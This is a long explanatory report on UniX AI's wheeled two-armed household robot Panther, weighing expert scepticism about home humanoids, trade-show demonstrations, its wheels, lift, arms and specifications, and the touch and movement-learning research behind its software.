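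Yet Brooks's essay also gives a good reason to think two-finger grippers could do a lot of housework. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a robot can fold towels and T-shirts with hands that only open and close. It can check its grip by camera, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Making a bed and wiping a worktop look like similar chores. A robot like Panther would probably fail at Brooks's own example of a job that needs touch, which is pulling the right object out of a bag pocket he cannot see into.

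### The danger of a fall

Brooks's other main objection is to walking. Today's humanoids keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard whenever they start to tip. If a robot falls anyway, its stiff metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone badly. Larger robots are much more dangerous, because doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions gives it eight times the mass. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He does not expect regulators to certify such machines for work among people until someone designs a safer one.

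Makers of legged robots take the danger seriously. Agility Robotics keeps its warehouse humanoids in enclosures away from staff, according to Understanding AI (2026), a technology newsletter that surveyed the field around the start of September. The newsletter also reported that 1X would not accept families with young children in its home-testing programme this year, even though its NEO robot is light.

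This objection mostly does not apply to Panther. In a reply to a reader, Brooks wrote that wheeled robots are "inherently safer" than a machine that can fall on someone when it loses power. He also predicted that makers would soon replace legs with wheels, give many robots two-finger grippers and still call them humanoids. Five months later, UniX AI introduced Panther, which fits that description almost exactly. However, Brooks expected such robots to do specialised jobs, so he would probably object less to Panther's body than to the list of chores in its publicity.

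### Fifteen tasks for an eight-year-old

In September 2025 Holson also gave roboticists a way to test the argument by publishing 15 tasks that most eight-year-olds could do, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that current methods cannot learn such tasks at all.

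The details support the sceptics more. Understanding AI reported that the robot succeeded in 52 per cent of its attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person at almost every task. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, the researchers recorded 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. UniX AI's figure of five to ten demonstrations would be a large advantage if it held for a task as fiddly as this one.

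Holson published a harder list of tasks in January 2026. It includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. It also includes two longer jobs, frying an egg sunny-side up and taking out a home's rubbish, that take a person under five minutes. More than seven months later, the newsletter reported that it had found no announced solution to any of them. UniX AI's film and Figure's home trials suggest that robots can do some of these chores when an attempt goes well.

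### Sprints and working hours

The sceptics distrust most of the events where the public sees humanoids. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Several runners, including the winner, then crashed into a padded barrier. Staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of them away on stretchers, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

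Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University who also works at Agility, told AP that "true progress will be measured in warehouses and factories". He wanted to see humanoids work there autonomously for hours and produce real economic value. A running track, by contrast, is flat and predictable, and the robot does not have to pick anything up. The contests in housework and hotel service are much closer to useful work, but teams prepare for a known event and run it once or twice, so even a win is little evidence that a robot can do the same chore reliably dozens of times.

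Hurst's standard suits Agility, which sells robots to those customers, but the company may soon be judged by it too. Agility has contracts to supply 1,000 of its newest robots for three years at $100,000 per robot per year, according to Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*. Each robot can work for 90 minutes after a nine-minute charge, which in theory allows almost 22 hours of work a day. Deliveries start in the first half of 2027, so the contracts reflect what customers hope for before any results are available.

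A robot could also meet Hurst's standard by moving identical bins all day, which is roughly what Agility's robots do now. That would show stamina and reliability, but a household robot must also cope with variety. Hurst himself estimated that robots would need another ten years to do useful work in homes, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. For Panther, his standard is most useful in hotels, where UniX AI could report hours worked and rooms finished without waiting for household customers.

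Marc Theermann, the chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, was even more doubtful about homes. He said in an article excerpted by Longreads (2025) that he was not sure the company believed in household humanoids "in the foreseeable future". He works in the field, as Boston Dynamics makes Atlas, one of the best-known humanoids, but the company sells mainly to industry.

### What reporters saw at CES and IFA

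Journalists could watch household robots in person at the trade shows of 2026. At CES in Las Vegas in January, most of them wrote about CLOiD, a robot from the South Korean electronics company LG. CLOiD is a fair comparison for Panther because both have two arms and move on wheels, although CLOiD has human-like hands.

On stage, CLOiD put one piece of clothing into a washing machine "almost painfully slowly", according to a Bloomberg report that The Star published as *Humanoid robots pour coffee, fold laundry at CES. Painfully slowly* (2026). S&P Global's *Hands are hard, but robots give physical AI high five at CES* (2026) reports that loading a single towel took a little over 30 seconds. At that rate, loading 20 items would take at least ten minutes.

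LG's CLOiD had more trouble with folding. It took a towel from a basket, spread it on a table, and tried to fold it in half and then in thirds, but ended up with a crumpled heap, according to Tom's Guide's *I saw the LG CLOiD robot fold laundry at CES 2026* (2026).

In a longer routine of about 15 minutes, the robot also took milk from a fridge, put a croissant in an oven, sorted and folded laundry, and handed the presenter a set of keys from a sofa. But LG had choreographed the routine carefully. Briefly's *LG's CLOiD robot can fold laundry and serve food... very slowly* reported that the fridge and oven doors opened by themselves and that a robot vacuum cleaner cleared CLOiD's path. In an ordinary kitchen, the robot would have to open the oven door itself. LG did not seem to consider the robot ready, and AARP's *Digital Health, AI and Lots of Robots* reported that tests in real homes were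 not expected before 2027.

Bill Ray, chief of research at the market research firm Gartner, told Bloomberg that humanoids "look great walking on stage, but are entirely impractical in use". He expected robots built for one job, such as mowing or laundry, to dominate in the near future. Robert Playter, then running Boston Dynamics, made a similar point about his industry's acrobatics in Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026): "The hard stuff is useful work."

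In September, reporters at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin were still watching robots load washing machines. Issel (2026), in *Laundry, backflips and panda suits*, described a SwitchBot robot that picked up clothes, put them in the machine and closed it. The robot completed a useful step but was noticeably slow. The D7, a humanoid from China's Pudu Robotics, picked up objects on request, took selfies with visitors and made a heart shape with its hands. On the show's runway, one robot wobbled as it got up from the splits and a robotic dog fell over.

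Trade shows are a poor place to judge a robot. Lighting, crowds and nervous engineers can make it look worse than it is, and a careful script can make it look better. The reporters also watched only a handful of attempts. Still, several of them independently saw household robots struggle with laundry, and they had nothing to sell.

Before these shows, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that household humanoids in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". That forecast has held up well so far, as 1X is still promising its first home deliveries in November.

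### The optimists' reply

Optimists can point out that the field is moving faster than these demonstrations suggest. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Within days, Skild AI announced a similar result using a single video, for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. If those abilities extend to ordinary homes, robots will soon need far fewer examples than the 176 used for the sock.

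Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, has become more optimistic too. In August he expected a "ChatGPT moment" for robots in two to three years, or five to ten at the slowest. By October he thought it could come within one or two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). Wang said his engineers were getting very good results running OpenAI's GPT-6 on their robots, and that its successor might remove the remaining obstacles.

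Wang's forecast deserves some weight because his company, Unitree, builds humanoids and tests them in homes and factories. Unitree had just listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, where its shares rose 460 per cent on the first day. Wang gave no success rates for the tests, but he admitted that the robots were still not efficient or versatile enough for large-scale use.

Wang defined the breakthrough as a robot that can complete about 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar settings, working from spoken or written instructions. This would be a major advance on Figure's three rehearsed chores. But a robot could meet that standard and still fail at one task in five in most homes and be nearly useless in the rest, so the breakthrough could arrive some years before a dependable household product.

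Robots have also begun to work for longer periods in public. Seven AlphaBot robots served drinks to journalists for seven consecutive days during the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua wrote that the robots worked reliably but did not report how many drinks they served, how many hours they worked or how often staff had to help. Serving drinks at a fixed station is also much easier than tidying a stranger's kitchen.

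The best evidence is a non-humanoid robot from the French company Gobano Robotics. The company reported that the robot folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5 per cent success rate (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). It worked at 68 per cent of a person's pace and corrected its own mistakes. Only 11 months earlier, CLOiD was leaving towels in a heap.

Gobano's robot grips with simple pincers, so its result supports UniX AI's choice of gripper and weakens the argument that robots need human-like hands to do useful work. The result also supports Ray's argument, because Gobano built the robot for one job. The robot folded white towels from a pile in one laundry, whereas Panther would have to find the towels before folding them.

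Sceptics cite the history of self-driving cars as a reason for caution about such rapid gains. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021. In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo operates in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Understanding AI expects household robots to follow a similarly slow path from good demonstrations to wide use. The comparison should worry anyone about to order a robot, but it is little reason to think the robots will never work.

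### What would change a sceptic's mind

Brooks would be most persuaded by a robot that learned by current methods to do jobs requiring touch, with objects it had never handled. Hurst wants hours of autonomous work that a customer will pay for. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University proposed measures better suited to a home. He would ask whether a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, recover from its own mistakes and work for a long time before a person has to step in. He noted in October that no robot could yet reliably do the laundry from basket to ironing board.

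A maker could combine these measures in one trial, with robots doing the laundry every day for a month in a few dozen homes that the maker had neither chosen nor used for training. Outside observers would record each failure and each time a person helped, including by remote control. A robot that needed help once in the month would have a success rate of about 97 per cent, far higher than Physical Intelligence and Figure achieved on simpler jobs. Most owners could accept that, even if the laundry took all afternoon and the robot could not find keys at the bottom of a bag.

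## Wheels or legs: what Panther's body can do in a home

Panther has a four-wheeled base, an upper body that moves up and down, and two arms with an unusually large number of joints. However good its software is, it can work only where the base can drive and the arms can reach. This design suits a home on one level, but in a house with stairs the robot could work on only one floor.

### The base

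Each of Panther's four wheels drives and steers. If all four point forward, the robot moves in a straight line. If they swivel by 90 degrees, it moves sideways without turning. To turn on the spot, the robot points its wheels along a circle around the middle of its base and rolls them around it.

The software calculates an angle and a speed for each wheel. Suppose the base is to move forward at speed *v* and left at speed *u* while turning anticlockwise at rate *ω*. A wheel that sits a distance *x* ahead of the centre and *y* to its left must then move forward at *v − ωy* and left at *u + ωx*, which together determine its angle and speed. When *ω* is zero, all four wheels have the same angle and speed, and the robot moves without turning.

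The older Wanda 2.0 has a simpler base. RBTX's dealer listing, *UniX AI Wanda 2.0*, describes it as a differential drive, which steers by running the wheels on each side at different speeds. It can turn on the spot but cannot slide sideways, so to move half a metre along a worktop it has to turn, drive and turn back. Panther can make the same move while still facing the worktop. Gasgoo said sideways movement would help in commercial kitchens and shop aisles, and it would also help in a narrow home kitchen.

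UniX AI's April releases do not give the width of Panther's base or the height of the bumps it can cross. The closest guide is *人形机器人产品手册*, a July 2026 brochure from another Chinese maker whose robots have the same kind of base. That base is 61 centimetres wide and 76 long. The robot needs a passage 75 centimetres wide to drive through and 95 centimetres wide to turn around, so it would have to back out of a hallway 85 centimetres wide. It can cross a threshold 20 millimetres high and a gap 30 millimetres wide, and climb a slope of 11 degrees.

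### The lift

Panther's upper body moves up and down by 80 centimetres, compared with 26 for Wanda 2.0. Its arms extend nearly a metre, according to Ticong. If a robot's shoulders are 1.1 metres above the ground, an arm that long can't quite reach the floor. Lowering the shoulders to about half a metre lets the robot pick up a sock some distance in front of its base or reach into a washing machine. Raising them brings high shelves within reach.

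Panther's published heights do not fit this lift very well. The company's release, carried by IPS News, gives a height of 160 to 175 centimetres, a range of only 15 centimetres. Wanda 2.0's height ranges from 142 to 168 centimetres, which matches its 26-centimetre lift. Panther's arms may slide down a column while its head stays up, or the release may give only its usual standing heights. The difference matters for jobs near the floor, because a camera that stays at head height cannot see far under a bed.

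### Why eight joints help

A robot needs six numbers to place its hand, three for its position and three for its orientation. An arm with six joints can usually reach a given placement in only a few ways, and a cupboard door may block all of them. With a seventh joint, the elbow can swing up or down while the hand stays still, as a person's can when their palm is flat on a table.

Each of Panther's arms has eight joints, two more than it needs to put its hand in a given position and orientation. Gasgoo reported that eight joints make it easier to avoid obstacles in confined spaces than the usual seven. For example, the robot could keep its elbow clear of a tap while holding its forearm away from a stack of plates. The disadvantages are the cost and weight of another motor, and more possible movements for the software to choose between.

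Panther can also move its base and lift to get a better angle, so the eighth joint matters less than it would on an arm bolted to a table. But a base is slower and less precise than an arm. The base described in the brochure stops within 15 millimetres of its target, while the arms repeat a position to within 0.03 millimetres.

### Counting the 34 degrees of freedom

UniX AI wrote on 8 April that Panther has "34 high-DoF joints". It probably meant 34 degrees of freedom in total, since most robot joints have one each. The release does not list them, but published figures account for many.

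The two arms together have 16 degrees of freedom and the head has two, according to Rock-Torcivia. Four wheels that each steer and drive add eight more, and the lift adds at least one. LimX Dynamics, which makes a legged humanoid called Oli, counts a two-finger gripper as one degree of freedom, so a pair would bring the count to 29 and leave five unaccounted for.

The missing five may be in the torso. *AI 智能雙臂操作平台*, a description of a two-armed robot from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists four degrees of freedom in the robot's lifting waist. Rainbow Robotics counts six in the torso of its wheeled RB-Y1. Six in Panther's torso, including the lift, would bring the total to exactly 34, but this could be a coincidence. Makers differ in what they include. LimX, for example, leaves the gripper out of Oli's total of 31.

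Totals for degrees of freedom can be unreliable. RBTX lists 18 for Wanda 2.0, the sum for its two arms and head, while Humanoid.Guide's directory entry, *Wanda 2.0*, lists 22. It would be more useful for a buyer to know whether Panther can bend or twist at the waist, because that affects how far it can lean across a bed.

### Gripper, sensors and computing

Each arm ends in a two-finger gripper that adapts to the shape of an object. In its release of 12 April, UniX AI said the grippers could handle tableware, clothing, small appliances and cleaning tools. It also said its UniTouch software combines vision with "tactile feedback" to judge an object's weight and material and how firmly the robot is holding it. The phrase "vision-generated touch" in the release carried by IPS News suggests the robot still relies at least partly on camera estimates. These could help with a glass in plain view,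 but much less once the gripper hides the point of contact.

The head has a pair of ordinary colour cameras and an RGBD camera, which also measures the distance to each point in the picture. Six microphones pick up voice commands. An ultrasonic sensor measures distance by echo, which helps near glass doors, which cameras and lasers can miss.

Several articles say that Panther navigates with lidar, which maps a room by laser. Rock-Torcivia lists a top-mounted 3D lidar as an option. Panther may have another lidar as standard, as Wanda 2.0 does, but a buyer should check which sensors the quoted price includes.

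The motors run on a 48-volt supply. For the same power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the heat lost in the wiring to a quarter, so the robot can draw a short burst of power more easily. UniX AI says the 48-volt supply makes sudden and fast movements more stable. The choice is sensible but not special, as the RB-Y1 and the robots in the brochure also use 48 volts.

UniX AI says Panther's computer can perform up to 2,070 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Humanoid Hub, a robot directory, lists the same figure for the Nvidia Jetson Thor computer in 1X's NEO, so Panther probably uses that computer too. The directory's figure is for FP4, low-precision arithmetic that stores each number in four bits, and the computer is slower at higher precision. If the two robots share a computer, Panther has no advantage over NEO in computing power.

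### The February demonstration video

Most scenes in the February launch video seem intended to show off the arms. According to Gasgoo, the robot poured wine, using a model of how liquid flows to predict the rising level and stop when the glass was full. It also played cards, which required separating thin cards and keeping a steady grip through a long sequence of moves.

An embroidery scene required the robot to guide its hand to within millimetres. In another scene, it fetched clothes and adjusted where it would grip them as they moved. In the kitchen scene, several robots shared the cutting, serving and cleaning, whereas a household would normally have only one.

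The golf swing was the best test of the robot's whole body. With both hands on the club, the arms and the club form a closed loop, so if one arm is off, it pushes against the other. The software has to coordinate the forces in both arms while the swing shifts the robot's weight to one side. A good swing suggests that the base is steady and the motors respond quickly.

These are impressive skills for a robot with two-finger grippers, but cards and embroidery are of little use in housework. The chores in the household video from the end of March look less difficult but are closer to what a buyer would want.

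### Figures that conflict

Panther's basic specifications vary by source. Besides the company and the news reports, two websites give figures. Humanoid.Guide's *Panther*, a directory entry that the site marks "Not verified", describes the robot as a machine for warehouses and factories. BriefGlance's *UniX AI's Panther Robot Rolls Into Homes, But Is Society Ready?* (2026) is an unsigned article.

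| Specification | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 6 to 12 hours, depending on use | Fox News |
| Running time | Up to 12 hours | Live Science |
| Running time | 8 to 16 hours | UniX AI, Ticong, Humanoid.Guide |
| Speed | 1.5 metres per second | Humanoid.Guide |
| Speed | 1.89 metres per second | Live Science |
| Payload | 12 kg with both arms together | UniX AI |
| Payload | 12 kg with each arm | BriefGlance |

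The conflict over payload is the easiest to settle. The company gives the figure as 12 kilograms "in dual-arm collaboration", so BriefGlance probably misread it. Shared equally, that is six kilograms per arm, enough for a full kettle or a heavy frying pan. Both arms together could carry a basket of wet washing. By comparison, the RB-Y1 can lift three kilograms with each arm.

The difference in speed hardly matters indoors. Panther would cross a ten-metre flat in just under seven seconds at the lower speed and a little over five at the higher. It should rarely go that fast near people anyway, because the robots in the brochure can need 70 centimetres or more to stop from 1.5 metres per second.

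Running time is the most important of the three and the hardest to determine. The April releases give neither the battery's capacity nor the work the robot did while the company timed it. A robot uses far less power waiting in a corner than scrubbing. *Media Monitor* describes a similar problem with Unitree's legged H2-X, whose claimed endurance of eight hours is for standing.

A rough calculation suggests that 16 hours of steady housework is unlikely. The RB-Y1's battery holds 1,270 watt-hours. With a battery that size, Panther's computer, sensors and motors could together use an average of only 79 watts over 16 hours, about as much as an incandescent light bulb. A battery three times as large would allow about 240 watts, which is more plausible for light work.

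Some of the figures may also have come from the older robot. RBTX lists Wanda 2.0 with a running time of 8 to 16 hours, a payload of 12 kilograms and a speed of 1.5 metres per second. All three match figures published for Panther, although Panther has a different base, a longer lift and an upgraded power supply. UniX AI may have designed Panther to the same targets, or it may have reused the old numbers before measuring the new robot.

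### Energy and balance

A robot on four wheels can stand at a sink without leg motors to keep it upright. A walking robot has to keep making small corrections to keep its balance, and if its knees are bent, their motors have to hold up its weight. This matters in housework, where a robot spends much of its time standing at a worktop or beside a bed.

Makers' figures give a rough idea of how much energy wheels save. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* lists a 605 watt-hour battery and a typical running time of 90 minutes for its four-legged robot, which weighs 32.5 kilograms. That is an average of about 400 watts, or 12 watts per kilogram. The lighter wheeled robots in the brochure weigh up to 135 kilograms and run for at least eight hours on about 3,840 watt-hours. They average at most 480 watts, or less than four watts per kilogram.

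The comparison is crude because the robots do different work, and Spot's figure includes a lot of walking. It still suggests that wheels save a good deal of energy. Unitree says one of its legged humanoids runs for about three hours on a battery, half the lowest figure for Panther. A wheeled robot can also carry a heavier battery low in its base, where the weight helps keep it upright.

Wheels avoid the falls that Brooks warned about, but Panther could still tip over in principle. Suppose its front and back wheels are 50 centimetres apart, its 80 kilograms are centred between them, and it holds a 12-kilogram load 90 centimetres in front of its centre. The load is then 65 centimetres beyond the front wheels, so its forward leverage is 12 × 0.65, or 7.8 kilogram-metres. The robot's own weight resists with 80 × 0.25, or 20 kilogram-metres.

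On those assumptions, Panther has a large margin against tipping over. Stretching out its arms would reduce that margin by moving some of its own weight forward, and braking hard with the upper body raised would reduce it further. The software therefore needs to limit the robot's speed when it carries something heavy, but this is much easier than teaching a legged robot to walk with a tray.

### Other makers who chose wheels

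Other robot makers have also chosen wheels. The Chinese maker Agibot sells legged humanoids for showrooms and entertainment but put its G2 factory series on wheels to save battery power, according to BGR's *CES 2026*. The German company Neura introduced a wheeled version of its existing 4NE1 humanoid in 2025. Industry EMEA's *German Robotics Pioneer NEURA at IFA 2025 Berlin* gives efficiency, safety and energy use as the reasons and recommends the wheeled version for hospitals, restaurants and care homes as well as industry.

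Hospitals and factories tend to have level floors, wide doors and lifts, so a robot there loses little by having wheels instead of legs. Private homes are less uniform. X Square Robot's product page for the Quanta x1 Pro, another wheeled, two-armed robot, lists the home among its uses. That robot can cross obstacles four centimetres high, twice the height given in the brochure, and its arms can work from the floor up to 1.6 metres.

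Some designers are combining wheels with legs. A Chinese state research institute showed one such robot, called Centaur, that can walk steadily or roll at speed, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *From firefighting to patrol* (2025). A hybrid might suit a house well, but it would cost and weigh more than a robot with only a wheeled base.

The American startup Tuesday Labs plans to use legs instead of a lift like Panther's in its home robot, Voxel. The robot will fold its Z-shaped legs to reach low shelves and, like Panther, will have simple grippers rather than elaborate hands. *Media Monitor* reports that Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign and that deliveries will not start before 2028.

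### Panther in a flat and in a two-storey house

Before the 2025 games, UniX AI trained its robots on doors 75 to 80 centimetres wide, a reasonable range for an ordinary home such as a single-floor flat with a kitchen, living room, bedroom, bathroom and balcony. An open door and its frame take up a few centimetres, so an 80-centimetre door leaves a gap of about 75. Wanda 2.0 and the brochure's lighter robots can both fit through that gap.

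If Panther needs the same space, it can reach the kitchen, living room and bedroom, but with little clearance. A 70-centimetre bathroom door would probably be too narrow. The household film shows Panther cleaning a toilet, so it fitted through the bathroom door in at least one home.

The floor could cause trouble too. A flat metal strip between two rooms is no problem, but a five-centimetre balcony sill is too high even for X Square's robot. Cables and thick rugs could also stop the wheels. Toys are less of an obstacle if the robot can pick them up, though it would then have to clear a path before starting its chore.

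A double bed is about 1.5 metres wide, so Panther's arm, which is just under a metre long, cannot reach the far edge from one side. The robot would also need a gap of about 75 centimetres on both sides of the bed, or enough movement at the waist to lean across. Many small bedrooms have one side of the bed against a wall.

If the same rooms were on two floors, with the kitchen and living room downstairs and the bedroom and bathroom upstairs, Panther would need to climb stairs to reach them all. American stairs typically rise about 18 centimetres per step, according to Boston Dynamics. That is nine times the height the brochure's robots can cross, and BriefGlance states that Panther cannot climb stairs. At 80 kilograms, it is also too heavy for most owners to carry up. The table shows which chores from UniX AI's publicity it could reach if it were kept downstairs.

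| Chore | Flat | Two-storey house, robot downstairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open the bedroom curtains and wake the owner | Yes | No |
| Make the bed | Yes, with space on both sides | No |
| Fry an egg for breakfast | Yes | Yes |
| Wipe the worktops | Yes | Yes |
| Clean the toilet | If the door is wide enough | Only if there is one downstairs |
| Load the washing machine | Yes | Yes, once someone brings the clothes down |
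| Hang up the washing | Indoors, but not over a high balcony sill | Indoors, downstairs |
| Tidy and dust the living room | Yes | Yes |

A single Panther could not do the morning routine from the film in this house, because it would have to wake its owner upstairs and then cook breakfast downstairs. The owner could buy a second robot or install a lift. Otherwise, Panther would work mainly in the kitchen and living room, where it could still save a family a lot of work.

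Legs would help only if the robot could use them reliably on stairs while carrying things. Spot can climb ordinary stairs and single steps up to 30 centimetres high, but it has four legs and a low body. A two-legged robot carrying a laundry basket has a harder job because the basket may hide the next step, and a fall could damage the robot and the house.

The wheeled body therefore suits many city flats, including the sort UniX AI could easily use for testing in Suzhou. It seems less suited to the wealthy families abroad whom the company wants as customers, because they often live in large houses with several floors. Wide doors and spacious kitchens would suit Panther, but without a lift it could not get to upstairs bedrooms to make the beds.

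## Whether Panther can do chores by itself

Panther's body has the reach for most of the kitchen jobs in its publicity, but the software has to control the work. To handle an egg, for example, it has to find the egg, pick it up without crushing it and detect if it falls on the floor. UniX AI says three systems do this work. UniFlex learns movements from demonstrations and adapts them to new rooms, UniTouch combines vision with touch, and UniCortex divides a long chore into steps.

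Yang co-wrote two papers on touch, one of which introduced UniTouch. UniX AI appears to have published no paper on UniFlex or UniCortex, and no test results for Panther.

### How UniFlex copies a movement

Many robotics companies now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In the 2025 interview published by KrASIA, Yang said he believed in this approach in the long run, but that companies did not yet have enough robot data for it. UniFlex instead uses one part of the software to find the key points in the camera image and another to plan the path through them.

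Yang said UniFlex was related to dynamic movement primitives, an established way to store a movement so that a robot can reuse it. In a simple version, one formula sets the acceleration of the robot's hand at every moment:

acceleration = *K*(*g* − *y*) − *Dv* + *f*

Here *y* is the position of the hand, *v* is its velocity and *g* is the goal. The first term pulls the hand towards the goal like a spring, and the second slows it down. The software learns the last term, *f*, from the demonstrations. This term pushes the hand off the direct route, for example in a curve around the edge of a door, and fades to zero so that the hand settles at the goal. If the next door has its handle ten centimetres further left, the software changes *g* and the path shifts to match.

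UniX AI has not said how closely UniFlex follows this formula. But a method like this could plausibly work with the five to ten demonstrations Yang mentioned, because the robot only has to learn the shape of one movement. A separate perception model, trained beforehand, recognizes door handles.

The method also helps explain why the wide door at the 2025 robot games required new demonstrations. Shifting the goal of an old movement does not create a new way to close a door. The overnight repair was impressive, but a success rate cannot be estimated from one success.

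The disadvantage of separating the two parts is that the movement can only be as accurate as the key points. If glare makes the software misjudge a cup's position by two centimetres, the robot may pour onto the table even if it moves smoothly.

UniX AI has described UniFlex with varying confidence. On 12 April it said UniFlex gave Panther "rapid spatial understanding of unfamiliar homes". In the release carried by IPS News a few days later, it wrote of "early emergent capabilities in generalized task execution". The second description is more believable for a system that learns one movement at a time.

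### What UniCortex would have to do

UniX AI has disclosed the least about UniCortex. The company says UniCortex breaks a job such as making breakfast into a sequence of actions, changes the plan when the surroundings change, and resumes after an interruption. The company has not said what kind of model UniCortex is or how it was tested, and Yang did not discuss it in the 2025 interview.

Even frying an egg takes quite a lot of planning. The pan has to be on the hob before the robot adds the oil, and the robot has to check that the egg is in the pan before it throws away the shell. If someone calls it to the front door halfway through, it should turn off the hob first. When it comes back, it has to check what has changed, because someone in the family may have finished cooking the egg.

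A planner needs an accurate record of what the robot has done and what condition the kitchen is in. Keeping that record is harder than writing a list of steps, which ordinary chatbots can do. UniX AI has not explained how UniCortex finds out whether a step worked, although a long chore depends heavily on knowing this.

### The first touch paper

The touch research is much better documented. It uses a sensor called GelSight, a soft gel pad about 1.5 centimetres across with a camera behind it. When the pad presses against an object, the gel changes shape and reflects coloured light differently. The camera records this as a picture, so researchers can study touch with software designed for images.

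Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Touch and Go*, used this sensor outside the laboratory, walking in pairs through classrooms, apartments, streets, playgrounds and hiking trails. One person pressed the sensor against each object about three times while the other filmed. They collected about 13,900 touches from an estimated 3,971 objects, whereas earlier datasets collected by robots had covered fewer than 200 objects each.

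The researchers trained a model to match each touch with the right picture. They then applied what it had learned to an older set of recordings from a robot arm, using a simple classifier to predict whether the robot would grasp an object successfully. The classifier was right 78.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.0 per cent using a model trained on labelled photographs and 56.1 per cent by chance. The touch model also helped to identify materials, with 54.7 per cent accuracy against 18.6 per cent by chance.

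When the team trained the model on only a quarter of the material categories, its accuracy on grasps fell to 62.3 per cent. This fits Yang's later view that variety in the data matters more than quantity, but does not prove it, because removing materials also reduced the amount of data.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that most of *Touch and Go* was collected around the University of Michigan and that the people pressing the sensor did not use a consistent force. UniX AI was less careful in its 12 April release, which called it "the largest existing vision-haptic dataset". It had the most objects of the datasets its creators compared in 2022, but Yang's 2024 paper lists 120,000 samples from it, fewer than the roughly 180,000 from each of two other datasets, one of which is simulated.

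### How UniTouch connects touch with words

*Binding Touch to Everything* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced UniTouch to connect touch with language without asking people to describe thousands of touches. UniTouch builds on ImageBind, an existing model that turns pictures, text and sounds into lists of numbers. ImageBind gives related things similar lists, so the list for a photograph of a brick wall is close to the list for the word "brick".

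The researchers left ImageBind's picture model unchanged and trained a new model for touch. It turns each reading into 1,024 numbers, which should be as close as possible to the numbers for a picture of the same spot. For a batch of *B* matching pairs, the training minimises this error:

*L* = −(1/*B*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*t*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*t*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ / τ) ]

The list for a touch is *t*ᵢ, the list for its picture is *v*ᵢ, and their dot product measures how similar they are. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct picture among all those in the batch. The constant τ, set at 0.07, controls how sharply the model favours the most similar picture. The researchers added the same error calculated in the other direction, from pictures to touches.

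This training used no text, but ImageBind had already placed pictures near the words that describe them, so touches that moved close to the right pictures also moved close to the right words. UniTouch could then compare a touch with phrases such as "This feels like wood" and choose the closest one.

Different sensors were a problem because they produce very different pictures of the same surface. In one test, a basic model named materials correctly 43.1 per cent of the time after training on one dataset, but only 21.4 per cent after training on several. The team added learned inputs for each type of sensor and drew three-quarters of every batch from a single dataset. That stopped the model from finding matches by recognising the sensor, and its accuracy rose to 52.7 per cent.

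The table gives some of the main results. For the third column, the researchers trained a simple classifier for the task on top of UniTouch. For the last column, UniTouch compared the touch with phrases, without any training for the task.

| Task and data | Chance | With a trained classifier | With phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the material, *Touch and Go* | 5.0% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Name the material, real objects and an unfamiliar sensor | 14.2% | 61.2% | 33.2% |
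| Predict whether a grip will hold, real robot | 52.3% | 82.3% | 65.5% |
| Predict whether a grip will hold, simulated objects and an unfamiliar sensor | 50.7% | 75.8% | 64.7% |

The grip predictions are the most relevant to housework. A grip counted as a failure if the object slipped by more than three centimetres. A robot that can predict a slip before it lifts a glass can adjust its fingers first. Predictions that are 82.3 per cent accurate would be useful, but almost one in five would be wrong. All of these tests used recorded or simulated touches, and none required a robot to finish a chore.

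### From the research to Panther

The original UniTouch needs a reading from a touch sensor. Yang said in 2025 that the company's robots did not have such sensors, and neither R&D World nor Live Science listed any among Panther's components in April 2026. Panther may have them anyway, but if it doesn't, it cannot use the grip prediction that scored 82.3 per cent.

UniX AI instead uses the term "vision-generated touch". Yang told 36Kr that the software lets robots "imagine" how an object should feel from its appearance. The 2024 research included an early form of this, a model that generated a touch reading from a photograph. To test it, Yang and colleagues generated a second reading from a written caption for the same photograph and used a classifier to judge whether the two readings showed the same material. The classifier judged that they did 55.3 per cent of the time.

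That test compared two imagined touches with each other, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that either matched the real object. So the published evidence for the ability most like the one UniX AI claims for Panther is weaker than the evidence for grip prediction.

Imagined touch could still help Panther choose a gentle grip for a wine glass and a firm one for a frying pan. But it can't detect that a particular glass is slippery with washing-up liquid unless the camera captures the liquid or the glass starting to slide.

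### The arithmetic of a long chore

Frying an egg takes ten or more steps, from fetching the pan to turning off the hob. A morning's housework that also includes making the bed, wiping the worktops and doing the laundry could easily take 50. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps in a row is *p*ⁿ. A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of its steps would look capable in a short demonstration, but it would complete all 50 only 8 per cent of the time.

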